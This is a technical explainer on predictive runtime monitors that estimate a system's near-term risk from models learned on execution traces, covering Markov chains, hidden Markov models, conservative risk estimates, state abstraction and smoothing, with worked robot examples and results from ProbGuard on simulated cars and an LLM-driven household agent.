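# Predictive runtime monitors learned from execution traces: Markov chains, hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and the problem of conservative risk estimates

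## What a predictive monitor computes and what makes it conservative

A predictive runtime monitor is a program that watches a system as it runs and estimates how likely it is to violate a safety requirement in the near future. For example, it might estimate the probability that a drone or car will hit an obstacle, or that a piece of software will send a forbidden command. Many monitors base these estimates on a probabilistic model that engineers fit to recordings of earlier runs. The system can stop unnecessarily if the estimate is too high, or continue into an accident if it is too low. Because the recordings are finite, engineers cannot assume that the model's estimates are accurate.

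Monitors of this kind come from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks a running system against a formal requirement. Two older techniques, model checking and testing, have the same aim. Model checking examines every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system. It gives strong guarantees, but it needs a complete model, which often has too many states to fit in a computer's memory. Testing runs the real system on chosen inputs and gives no information about other inputs. Runtime verification examines a single execution, usually the one under way. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues write in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that the method covers few of the system's possible behaviours but can give very precise information about what the system is doing. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart note in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that it also works on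 black boxes, systems for which no model is available.

### From verdicts to probabilities

A monitor's input is a trace, the recorded sequence of states or observations from one run. While the system is still running, the trace is incomplete, so the verdict must account for the ways it could continue. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: "violated" if no continuation could meet the requirement, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose a program must not do some bad thing before it calls its start-up routine. The requirement is permanently violated if the bad thing happens first and permanently satisfied if the call does. Until one of them happens, the verdict is inconclusive, and a monitor with only two verdicts would have to give a misleading answer.

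The three verdicts are of little help for safety requirements, which usually take the form "this must never happen". Bartocci and colleagues note that a monitor can never declare such a requirement satisfied, because a bad continuation always remains possible. Take a robot that moves among obstacles and is at each step either Clear (C), Near an obstacle (N) or in Collision (X). It must never reach X. The verdict is "unknown" after both C, C, N, C and C, C, N, N. After C, C, N, X it is "violated", one step too late to act. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime verification in uncertain environment based on probabilistic model learning*, suspect that the inconclusive verdict may be the most common one in practice.

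A monitor can reach more definite verdicts by ignoring continuations that the system could never produce. In *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, Leucker judges the trace only against the continuations that a model of the program permits. The model may permit more than the program does, which keeps the computation manageable. Some "unknown" verdicts then become definite, but the robot's do not. Any accurate model of the robot permits a move from C to N and from N to X, so both C and N stay "unknown", although anyone watching would worry far more about N. The robot's operator needs to know which continuations are likely, and Leucker's verdicts take into account only which are possible.

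*Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee, 2019), a doctoral thesis that introduced a tool called Prevent, defines the output of a predictive monitor as the probability of the finite continuations of the execution so far that violate the requirement, or that satisfy it if the requirement is that something good should happen. For a safety requirement, this probability is the risk. The number of future steps it covers is the horizon, h. Without a horizon the figure is often useless, because a system with some small chance of failure at every step will almost surely fail if it runs forever, and the monitor would report a risk of 1 at every step.

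How to respond to a high risk estimate is a separate decision. *ProbGuard* (2025), which applies the method to agents driven by large language models, compares the probability of staying safe (one minus the risk) with a threshold. It lets the agent's developer choose whether the agent should then stop, call a human, or use a planner to return to safety. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee uses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as motivation. In both, a control system acted on faulty sensor readings and kept commanding the nose down. A monitor that predicted a likely dive from the sequence of commands could have disengaged the system and alerted the pilots.

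### The models behind the number

To compute a risk, the monitor needs probabilities for what comes next, and these have to come from data. Suppose the robot's engineers have recorded 52 episodes. All of them start in N, 50 end in C, and 2 end in X. The following table counts every recorded step by the state it started in and the state it led to.

| Step from | to C | to N | to X | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
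| C | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| N | 150 | 48 | 2 | 200 |

The simplest model for such data is a Markov chain. It has finitely many visible states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Dividing each count by its row total gives a chain in which the robot moves from N to X with probability 2/200, or 0.01, stays in N with probability 0.24 and returns to C with probability 0.75. From C it moves to N with probability 0.1 and never directly to X. With a horizon of one step, the risk is 0.01 in N and zero in C. With a horizon of two, the risk is 0.01 + 0.24 × 0.01 = 0.0124 in N and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 in C. With no horizon, the risk is 1 in both states.

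Often the monitor cannot observe the system's state directly. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a Markov chain whose states are hidden and which produces observations that depend on them. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, give the example of a car that is on dry road, on ice or off the road. The sensor reads "dry" on dry road and "icy" in the other two states. After the readings "dry" and "icy", the car is on ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1. After one more "icy" reading, these probabilities are 9/22 and 13/22, so the car is more likely than not off the road. The probability distribution over hidden states, given the observations so far, is called the belief.

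A monitor turns a belief into a risk by taking a weighted sum. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) give each state its own risk, such as the probability of a crash within the horizon, multiply it by the probability of being in that state, and add up the products. If the robot's position were hidden and the belief were 0.7 for C and 0.3 for N, the one-step risk would be 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. In their own example, an aircraft on its final approach must infer from noisy camera readings whether a maintenance vehicle is on the runway. Some behaviour, such as the choices of the vehicle's driver, can't be assigned a probability, so they assume the pattern of choices that makes the risk highest.

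A third kind of model, the Bayesian network, is a graph of random variables with arrows from some variables to others. It need not follow the system step by step. It stores the joint distribution of the variables as one table per variable, which gives the probability of each of that variable's values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. For the robot, the variables might record whether it came near an obstacle early in the run, whether it braked and whether it collided. Once the first two are known, the network gives a probability for the third. As Zhou and colleagues note, an HMM is itself a simple Bayesian network, with one hidden and one observed variable for each moment.

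Whatever the model, a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and it can make two kinds of mistake. Van der Maas and Junges call a trace unsafe if its true risk is above an upper threshold and safe if it is below a lower one; the two thresholds may coincide. A miss is an unsafe trace on which the monitor raises no alarm, and a false alarm is a safe trace on which it raises one. With both thresholds at 0.25, the rule "sound the alarm after two icy readings in a row" makes neither mistake on traces of up to three readings. The risk after dry, icy, icy is 13/22, while the riskiest trace without an alarm has a risk of only 0.1. Both definitions depend on the true risk and not on the outcome of the run, so an alarm at a true risk of 0.6 is correct even if no accident follows.

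### Two meanings of "conservative"

The term "true risk" assumes a standard that no learned model supplies. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, call that standard the ideal monitor. For each trace, it outputs the expected risk given everything observed, which is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. Only someone who knew the real system could build it. Its output would still depend only on the observations, so after the trace "dry, icy" it outputs 0.1 whether or not the car has left the road.

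A monitor is conservative if it never reports less risk than there is. Papers interpret this definition in two ways, and a monitor can be conservative under one interpretation but not the other.

Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, start from calibration. A monitor is calibrated if, among all the moments at which it reports a given probability, the event follows in just that fraction of cases. They work with the probability of staying safe, and they call the estimates conservative if

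P(safe | reported p) ≥ p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A monitor is conservative if, among the moments when it reports a risk of q, at most a fraction q are followed by a violation. Every calibrated monitor is conservative in this sense, because the fraction is then exactly q.

Skurka and colleagues, whose word is "cautious", demand more. If M is the monitor and M* the ideal one, they require

M*(τ) ≤ M(τ), for every trace τ.

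This condition implies the averaged one. The ideal monitor outputs the probability of a violation given the trace. Among all traces on which a monitor reports some risk q, the share that leads to a violation is therefore the average of the ideal monitor's outputs, weighted by how often each trace occurs. If each of those outputs is at most q, so is their average.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose 90% of traces carry no risk and 10% carry a risk of 0.2. A monitor that always outputs 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so it satisfies the definition of Cleaveland and colleagues. But it understates the risk tenfold on every risky trace, and with an alarm threshold of 0.1 it would miss all of them.

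The averaged guarantee also depends on the mix of situations. If dangerous traces came to make up half of the total, violations would follow in 10% of cases while the monitor still reported 2%. A monitor that is conservative on every trace stays conservative under any such change of mix, provided the risk of each trace stays the same. For an operator deciding about one particular run, this stricter definition is the one that matters, but it is harder to check in practice. Engineers can check the averaged condition by counting outcomes, whereas the trace-by-trace condition refers to the ideal monitor, which nobody has for a real system.

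A monitor that always outputs a risk of 1 is conservative by both definitions, but it is useless because its alarm never stops. Skurka and colleagues therefore define the task as finding the conservative monitor whose outputs are, on average, closest to those of the ideal monitor.

### Where a fitted model can understate the danger

Cleaveland and colleagues write that Markov chains, HMMs and Bayesian networks learned from execution data can all be used for predictive monitoring, but that because engineers fit these models to finite data, it is hard to guarantee anything about how a model's performance relates to the real system.

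For their own remedy, they prove that a monitor's estimates are conservative in the averaged sense if two main conditions hold. The model must never give a higher probability of safety than the real system has from the same starting point, and the estimates of the current state must be calibrated. For motion and control, they can build a model that covers everything the system might do. They cannot do this for perception, because its error rates come from samples and reflect average behaviour, and it is often unclear whether raising or lowering a probability would make the estimate more conservative. The first condition therefore remains an assumption, which they support with a study of simulated water tanks.

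Too few samples are the most obvious source of error. The robot's estimated risk of 0.01 in N rests on two collisions. If the true probability were 0.02, 200 independent steps from N would still contain two or fewer collisions almost one time in four, and the engineers could not tell that their estimate was half the true risk. The zero in the table also does not prove that the robot cannot pass straight from C to X. When Skurka and colleagues fitted HMMs by counting, the resulting monitor understated the risk on almost half the traces of a benchmark in which one robot tracks another, though mostly by a small margin. In another benchmark, built so that runs seldom enter certain regions, some high-risk traces were rated low-risk. The researchers instead propose interval HMMs, which give a range for each transition probability. These overstated the risk on nearly every trace of the robot benchmark.

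More data will not correct a poor choice of states. The state abstraction is the rule that maps the system's detailed condition to one of finitely many model states, and "Near" is a crude category. Suppose one step in twenty from N happens at high speed and carries a collision risk of 0.2, while the slow steps carry none. The average risk is 0.01, which agrees with the table, and a monitor that has only the label N will report 0.01 even when the robot is speeding towards a wall, however many episodes the engineers add. Skurka and colleagues tested the effect of losing such information by withholding some of the system's variables from the learner. Their proof that the learned model converges to the true one no longer applies in that setting, and in one such test, on a game of snakes and ladders, even the interval models understated the risk on a significant number of traces.

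Even with a good model, a monitor can predict badly if it starts from a poor estimate of the current state. Some designs save computation by keeping only the most likely hidden state, which Skurka and colleagues consider too imprecise for monitoring under uncertainty. In the car example, the most likely state after the observations "dry, icy" is "on ice". A monitor that keeps only that state gives a zero probability that the car is off the road, when the correct probability is one in ten.

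Finally, the system may change after the recordings end. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee assumes that the training runs are independent, free of noise, drawn from one fixed distribution and numerous enough to cover the state space. Zhou and colleagues observe that monitored systems change over time. If someone moves the shelves in the robot's warehouse or gives it a heavier load, the 52 episodes describe the system as it was before the change, and the risk of 0.01 may be wrong even if it was once exact.

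## Recording runs and choosing the states

Before fitting a model, engineers decide which runs to record and which situations the model will treat as different, and fitting cannot correct a bad decision about either.

### What the recordings must represent

The recorded runs should be independent draws from the distribution that the system will meet in use. Steps within a run are not independent. The robot's table holds 1,200 steps from 52 episodes, and all the steps of one episode share the same floor, load and battery. One very long recording can replace many short ones if the system gradually forgets where it started and settles into a single long-run pattern. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) relies on this condition. A robot whose run ends in a collision meets it only if someone resets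 the robot each time.

How a recording ends can also bias the transition counts. In the thesis, Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee draws run lengths from a geometric distribution, which gives every step the same chance of being the last, so the stopping point carries no information about the state. Field recordings often end for reasons related to the state. If a supervisor takes the controls whenever a crash looks likely, the logged run ends safely in N, and the count of steps from N to X is too low. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee also assumes that the logger loses nothing. If a logger drops the N between C and X, the log contains a direct step from C to X that never happened.

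Field logs come from real conditions, but they contain few failures and little information about places where the system has not yet been. A simulator can produce as many runs as the engineers want, including crashes, but someone has to choose its inputs. *ProbGuard* draws them uniformly by default and allows another distribution where the real one is known. If a warehouse floor is wet on 2% of days, a uniform choice between "wet" and "dry" makes half the simulated runs wet and probably overstates the risk. A simulator whose brakes always work understates the risk, and extra runs will not correct that.

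Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee shows how training conditions affect a monitor using the "dining philosophers", a standard problem in which processes sit in a ring and each needs the two forks beside it to eat. In the original algorithm, a philosopher that gets only one fork puts it down again. In a modified version, every philosopher except the monitored one keeps it. The thesis fits one HMM to runs of each version and applies both to the same trace, in which the monitored philosopher never eats. The HMM from the modified runs gives the higher probability of starvation and tends to raise more false alarms. The reverse case is worse for safety, because a monitor trained on runs where the neighbours release their forks would understate the risk when they keep them.

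Engineers can also cause faults on purpose. In another of the thesis's experiments, a program that only wastes processor time competes with the autopilot of a hexacopter, a drone with six rotors, until messages between the drone's processes fail. The thesis fits an HMM with 19 states to one second of execution under constant interference, then tests it on a flight in which the interference starts midway. With a horizon of 50 steps, the predicted risk peaks at 0.15, about 45 steps before the error. One trace is not enough to tell whether 0.15 was the right figure. At other moments the prediction drops to zero because the trace contains three identical system calls in a row, a sequence that never occurred in the training data. The monitor cannot match the sequence to any state, so it reports the lowest possible risk even though the model has no information about what follows.

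Runs with injected faults show what happens once a fault is present, but not how often faults arise. Suppose the robot's collision probability per step in N is 0.1 with a blocked sensor and 0.005 with a working one. If the engineers block the sensor for half the recorded steps from N, the fitted probability is 0.0525. If dirt blocks it for 1% of such steps in real use, the true average is about 0.006, so the fitted value is about nine times too high. When the sensor is blocked, though, the fitted value is only about half the true risk. Engineers can correct the average by reweighting the runs if they know how far they changed the frequencies, but they can correct the underestimate for a blocked sensor only by including the sensor's condition in the state.

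### Turning signals into states

Predicate abstraction describes each moment by the answers to a fixed list of yes/no questions. For the robot, these might be whether an obstacle is within one metre, whether the distance to it is shrinking, and whether the robot is touching it. A moment with the answers yes, yes and no becomes the state (1, 1, 0). With n questions there are at most 2ⁿ states, so three questions give at most eight. Engineers delete impossible combinations, such as contact with an obstacle more than a metre away. *ProbGuard* builds its states this way, with the help of domain experts.

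The questions taken from the safety requirement are enough to recognise a violation but may be useless for predicting one. For example, "never touch an obstacle" yields only the third question, and a Markov chain built on that question alone gives the same risk at every moment before the collision.

Engineers can divide the range of each continuous variable, such as position or speed, into intervals and treat each combination of intervals as one cell of a grid. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that for a system without control inputs the result is a finite Markov chain. It also covers interval Markov chains. The number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. Ten intervals for each of four variables make 10,000 cells and 100 million conceivable transitions. A finer grid makes the situations within a cell more alike, but it leaves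 fewer recorded steps per cell.

### Merging symbols that predict equally well

Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee works in the other direction, starting from the recorded symbols and merging those with similar power to predict the property. In the thesis's running example, coin flips simulate a die, and the monitor predicts whether the result will be a six. Each symbol combines the last flip with the die's result, if there is one yet. The simplest abstraction keeps the six and merges all other symbols. This loses information by treating "heads, undecided", which often comes just before a six, the same as "heads, four", which never does because the die has already landed.

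The thesis therefore scores each symbol by its k-gapped prediction support. For a run of n symbols, the score of symbol σ is

F(σ) = (number of positions j with σ at j and a target symbol at j + k + 1) / (n − k − 1),

where k is the number of steps in between. A t-test then groups the symbols whose average scores do not differ significantly, and symbols that score zero form a group of their own. With k = 2 and 1,000 simulated runs, the three undecided symbols score 0.0110, 0.0116 and 0.0116, and the five finished results other than six score zero. Nine symbols become three.

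This score can be misleading for a safety monitor because it measures how often a symbol and a failure occur together, without dividing by how often the symbol occurs. Suppose that in 100,000 steps a low-battery signal appears 10,000 times and a failure follows 100 times, while a brake fault appears 100 times and a failure follows every time. Both symbols score about 0.001. If they are merged, a failure follows 200 of 10,100 occurrences, so the model assigns a risk of about 2% to a brake fault that always ends in failure. With few recorded failures, a t-test may also miss a real difference between two symbols, and a dangerous symbol that preceded none of those failures is merged with the harmless ones.

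The thesis tests the method on Herman's algorithm, in which a ring of processes passes tokens around until only one token is left. The monitor predicts whether the ring will reach that stable condition in the next step. The models are learned from 1,000 simulated runs. The errors in the table are mean squared differences from the true probability, measured on 100 further runs.

| Processes | Symbols before merging | Symbols after | States, unmerged chain | States, merged chain | Error, merged chain | Error, HMM on merged symbols |
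|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 18 | 5 | 0.276 | 0.007 |
| 7 | 128 | 3 | 1,319 | 3 | 0.323 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 512 | 2 | 7,914 | 2 | 0.794 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 2 | out of memory | 2 | 0.875 | 0.014 |

With nine processes, merging cut the chain's training time from more than 37 hours to less than five minutes. But the merged chain had a mean squared error of 0.794, so its predictions were typically off by about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.13 for the HMM. The thesis gives no error for the unmerged chain, so it is unclear how much of the merged chain's error comes from merging.

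Predictions made from the start of a run looked much better, with merged chains for nine processes closely following the true probabilities. The thesis proves that, with enough data, a merged chain predicts as well as the true model from every state if the merged symbols seen so far still determine the system's state. When they don't, the thesis uses an HMM, whose hidden states can recover some of the distinctions lost in merging.

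### How merging breaks the Markov property

The assumption behind a Markov chain, that only the present state matters, is the Markov property:

P(next state | present state and all earlier states) = P(next state | present state).

A physical system may have this property when its state includes everything that affects its motion, but lose it when an observer records only a coarse label. Banse and colleagues give the example of a point that moves round a circle by a quarter turn plus a small random amount at each step. The point sometimes moves from region A₂ to region A₁, but never if it was in A₁ one step before it reached A₂. An observer who knows only the current region can therefore predict the next one better by also knowing the earlier regions, which would add nothing if the point's exact position were known.

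The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose N covers both approaching an obstacle and moving away from one. Every episode starts with the robot backing away from its charging dock, and whenever it enters N from C it is approaching an obstacle. The 200 steps from N might then divide as follows.

| Step from | to C | to N, receding | to X | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, approaching | 50 | 48 | 2 | 100 |
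| N, receding | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose also that these frequencies equal the true probabilities. The one-step risk is then 0.02 for an approaching robot and zero for a receding one. Merging the two rows restores the original row for N, whose risk of 0.01 is half the true risk for an approaching robot. The merged chain also underestimates the risk from C. A robot that moves from C to N is always approaching, so the true two-step risk from C is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, but the merged chain gives 0.001.

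As with the speeding robot, more runs do not help. The merged estimate converges to

w × 0.02 + (1 − w) × 0,

where w is the share of steps from N on which the robot is approaching, here one half. With a hundred times as many episodes, the engineers would have about 20,000 steps from N and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.009 to 0.011. For one-step predictions, the merged chain passes the averaged test of conservatism, because collisions do follow 1% of all steps from N, but it fails the trace-by-trace one.

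The share w also changes with the mix of situations, for instance when the warehouse layout changes. *ProbGuard* acknowledges the underlying problem that a coarse abstraction can violate the Markov property and bias the risk estimates. Its statistical guarantee does not cover this error.

### Splitting states and adding memory

The direct fix is to record whether the distance to the obstacle is shrinking and split N accordingly. If the robot has no such signal, it may be possible to infer this from earlier labels. Here, "N after C" always means the robot is approaching, so a chain whose states include the previous label gives the correct risks of 0.02 and zero. If the robot sometimes turned back towards the obstacle while still in N, one step of memory would recover only part of the difference in risk.

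Adding memory takes a lot of data, because a model with n labels and a memory of ℓ steps has up to n^ℓ states and n^(ℓ+1) transition probabilities. Banse and colleagues tested memories of one, two and three steps (one step being the ordinary Markov chain) on a simulated two-dimensional system with a grid of 25 cells, which gave 625, 15,625 and 390,625 probabilities. More memory brought the model closer to the true distribution at most horizons. In a second comparison, 81 cells with a memory of two steps did better than 729 cells with a memory of one, although both models had 531,441 probabilities.

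These results favour memory over finer grids, but they measure how well the model predicts the system's overall position. Each model came from a single recording of 100,000 observations, fewer than one for every five of the 531,441 probabilities. Such a recording could easily miss the few rare transitions that a collision monitor depends on.

Banse and colleagues also bound the error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If that distance is at most 0.01 at some future step, the model understates the probability of being in an unsafe region at that step by at most 0.01, so engineers could add 0.01 to the estimate to stay conservative. The bound is the smaller of two quantities. One grows with the horizon as approximation errors accumulate, and the other shrinks as the model and the system settle into the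 same long-run pattern. In practice the bound often exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, which makes it uninformative. It also assumes unlimited data, and the researchers leave open how many observations a given grid and memory require. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) presents an algorithm that builds the abstraction from data when the system's equations are unknown.

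Engineers can also start with few states and refine the model where it does not match the system. Skurka and colleagues do this for interval HMMs, using conformance testing to find the mismatches. Intervals alone do not correct badly chosen states. A range of 0 to 0.02 for the step from N to X would cover both the approaching and the receding robot, but a confidence interval around the merged estimate shrinks towards 0.01 as data accumulate. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee warns that extra states can repair a failure of the Markov property but may make the model too large, and they slow the monitor's estimation of the current state at runtime.

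### Checks before fitting

Engineers should first count the visits to each state and the number of separate runs those visits come from, because five hundred visits during one run may reflect conditions peculiar to that run. Even with good coverage, the record may not reveal a real risk. If a receding robot had a collision probability of 0.03 at each step, a record of 100 steps would still contain no collision about one time in twenty.

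For each zero in the table, the engineers need to decide whether the transition is impossible or merely unseen. The robot can't pass directly from C to X if it always takes longer than one recording step to cross the zone near an obstacle, but it might at a higher speed or a slower recording rate. To roughly estimate how much the data misses, the engineers can hold back some complete runs and count the states and transitions that appear only in those runs. The monitor also needs a rule for sequences it cannot match to any state, and it should not return zero for them, as the hexacopter's monitor does.

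The last check is whether history improves prediction. Engineers can divide the steps from each state by the state that came before and compare the frequencies, or they can fit models with and without memory and see which gives the held-back runs a higher probability. For the robot, comparing frequencies is enough to reveal the problem. The robot returned to C on 50 of the 100 steps that followed a C and on all 100 of the others, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The collisions alone would not have revealed the problem, because two collisions placed at random among the 200 steps would both fall in the 100 that followed a C about one time in four. Where history affects only the probability of failure, this kind of test can miss the effect until the recordings contain many more failures.

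## Learning a Markov chain when the state can be seen

If the monitor can read the system's state at every step, fitting a Markov chain is mostly counting, as with the robot's table of steps. It still involves several choices that can raise or lower the risk estimate.

### Estimating the transitions

Let n_ij be the number of recorded steps from state i to state j, and n_i the total number of recorded steps from i. The frequency estimate of the transition probability is n_ij / n_i. The robot's probability of 0.01 for the step from N to X is such an estimate. Any step that never occurred in the recordings gets a probability of zero, however short the recordings are.

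Laplace smoothing removes these zeros by adding a small constant a to the count of every permitted transition:

(n_ij + a) / (n_i + k_i a),

where k_i is the number of states that may follow i. The usual choice is a = 1, as if the engineers had seen every permitted step once more than they did. If C, N and X may all follow both C and N, the robot's probability of moving from N to X rises from 0.010 to 3/203, or 0.0148. The probability of moving from C to X rises from zero to 1/1003, or about 0.001.

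The result of smoothing depends on which transitions are permitted. In *ProbGuard*, domain experts rule out impossible steps, such as one from "collision" to "reached destination", and the probabilities of these steps stay at zero. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that fits Markov chains to the traces of agents driven by large language models (LLMs). For each state, it adds one to the count of transitions to every state and to both possible endings, success and failure. With eight states, if a state has ten recorded steps and none lead to failure, the estimated probability of moving from it to failure is 1/20. In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) deliberately omit smoothing and treat unseen transitions as absent, because they want to detect runs that differ from earlier ones. In a monitor that predicts failures, the same rule would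 give zero risk to any kind of failure not yet recorded.

Smoothing is not conservative in general. The smoothed estimate is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the uniform probability 1/k_i:

w × (n_ij / n_i) + (1 − w) × (1 / k_i), with w = n_i / (n_i + k_i a).

Smoothing raises every probability below 1/k_i and lowers every probability above it. The robot's collisions are rare, so smoothing raises their estimated probability. But if the robot also had a state "Skidding", where eight of ten recorded steps ended in a collision, smoothing would lower the estimated collision probability in this most dangerous state from 0.8 to 9/13, or about 0.69.

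Smoothing doesn't give an upper limit for rare events either. For the step from C to X, never seen in 1,000 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.003, three times the smoothed value. For the step from N to X, seen twice in 200 attempts, the limit is about 0.03, twice the smoothed value.

### Building the states from a tree of traces

Sometimes engineers have sequences of recorded symbols but no list of states. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee learns the states with Alergia, an algorithm that merges parts of the recordings that have similar continuations. In 2011 Mao and colleagues adapted this family of algorithms to learn Markov chains for model checking.

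Alergia first arranges the traces in a prefix tree. Each node represents one beginning of a trace and stores the number of traces that begin that way. In the thesis's example of a die simulated by coin flips, 1,000 runs give a tree with 16 nodes, including one for the empty beginning. Of these runs, 300 end before the first flip, 351 continue with heads and 349 with tails. The estimated probability of heads, given that the run continues, is 351/700, or about 0.50.

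A tree cannot contain loops, and few traces reach its deeper nodes. The algorithm therefore merges nodes whose continuations look similar. It starts with the root as the only finished state and takes candidates from the successors of finished states. If a candidate is compatible with a finished state, the algorithm merges the two, adding up their counts and those of the nodes below them. Otherwise the candidate becomes a finished state. In the example, "heads, tails, heads" merges with "heads", because the simulation has returned to where it was after the first flip. There is little evidence for this merge, since all 52 traces that reach "heads, tails, heads" stop there. The final chain has 13 states, as many as the true model, and its coin-flip probabilities lie between 0.48 and 0.52.

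One common compatibility test uses Hoeffding's bound, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. Two nodes with n₁ and n₂ visits are compatible if, for every possible next symbol, the observed frequencies f₁ and f₂ satisfy

|f₁ − f₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where α sets how strict the test is. With α = 0.05 and 100 visits to each node, the right-hand side is 0.27. A node that led to a collision 20 times in 100 would pass as compatible with one that never did, as long as their other frequencies agreed. The merged state would have a collision probability of 0.1, half the true risk at the dangerous node. To separate a collision probability of 0.02 from one of zero, the test would need more than 18,000 visits to each node. With little data, then, the algorithm tends to merge, and rare dangers disappear into harmless states.

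Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee cites a proof that, as the number of traces grows without limit, the learned chain agrees with the true one with probability one on every requirement of the kind the thesis considers. The proof assumes that run lengths follow a geometric distribution and gives no error bound for a finite number of traces.

### From the chain to a risk

For the requirement "never reach X", the monitor needs only the chain, because X is one of its states. Other requirements depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the robot must not be in N at three recorded moments in a row. The label N alone does not show how long it has been there. Engineers therefore write the requirement as an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels one by one and here counts the consecutive N's. The product model runs the chain and the automaton in step. Each of its states is a pair (s, q) of a chain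 state and an automaton state, and

P((s, q) → (s′, q′)) = P(s → s′) if reading s′ moves the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

If the robot has just entered N, it will break the rule within two steps with probability 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0576. If it has already been there for two moments, it will break the rule at the next step with probability 0.24.

In *ProbGuard*, many traffic rules have the form "when A happens, B must follow within K steps", and the automaton for such a rule is a countdown. It waits until A happens, then counts down from K. It returns to waiting if B happens and reports a violation if the count runs out. With K = 100 the automaton has 103 states, so a chain with 16 states could grow to 1,648 pairs of chain and automaton states.

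The monitor's designers then compute the risk backwards from the end of the horizon. Write r_h(s) for the risk within h steps from state s. With no steps left, r₀ is 1 for a violating state and 0 for every other. For each extra step,

r_h(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × r_{h−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′,

while violating states keep the value 1. For the robot, the risk within three steps is 0.01 + 0.24 × 0.0124 + 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.0137 from N, and 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0124 = 0.0021 from C. The following table gives the results with and without smoothing.

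| Horizon | From N, frequencies | From C, frequencies | From N, smoothed | From C, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0148 | 0.0010 |
| 2 steps | 0.0124 | 0.0010 | 0.0191 | 0.0034 |
| 3 steps | 0.0137 | 0.0021 | 0.0219 | 0.0060 |

Adding one count to each transition almost triples the estimated three-step risk from C. Most of the increase comes from the unobserved direct step from C to X.

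Engineers can compute these values before deployment and store them in a lookup table, with one entry for each combination of product state and horizon. For the household agents in *ProbGuard*, computing the probability at run time took 430 milliseconds per decision on average. With stored values, the delay was 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models, 28 for models with 16 states, and less than 50 for models with 32.

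The monitoring algorithm in the thesis shortens the horizon by one at every step and resets it to h when it reaches zero. With a horizon of three, a robot that stays in N would get a risk of 0.0137, then 0.0124, then 0.0100, although its danger has not changed. An alarm with a threshold of 0.012 would go off at the first two steps but not at the third. A monitor that looks up the risk for the full horizon in the table at every step avoids this problem.

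If every run of a system ends, the monitor needs no horizon, because the risk over the rest of the run is informative. *ProbGuard* computes this risk by default. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts the end of a run as a step into success or failure. In the robot example, this adds 50 steps from C to a state "Done". The robot's probability of ever colliding, starting from N, is then 0.01/0.26, or 0.038. This equals 2/52, the share of recorded episodes that ended in a collision, because every episode started in N.

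### Tests on simulated cars and household agents

*ProbGuard* combines these steps into a monitor that needs only a sequence of states, so it can watch a system however that system chooses its actions. The paper tests the monitor on two systems. The first is Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules, running in a simulator. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead, the colour of the traffic light and similar data. The second is a simulated household agent controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Adapting the monitor took about 250 lines of code for the cars and 200 for the household agent.

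The researchers fitted each chain to 30 traces per driving scenario or household task. They acknowledge that this is far fewer than their formal guarantee requires. For the driving scenarios they used unsmoothed frequencies, because smoothing would have made the required number of traces impractically large. The driving monitor therefore assigns zero probability to any transition missing from its 30 traces.

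The monitor raises an alarm when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. At 0.3, it warns only when the estimated risk exceeds 70%. The table shows the average number of seconds between the first warning and the violation in seven driving scenarios. The last column gives the results of REDriver at the strictest of its three settings. REDriver is an earlier monitor that measures how close the car's speed, distance and other signals are to breaking a rule.

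| Scenario and rule | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4. Stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
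| 7. Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% | not given |

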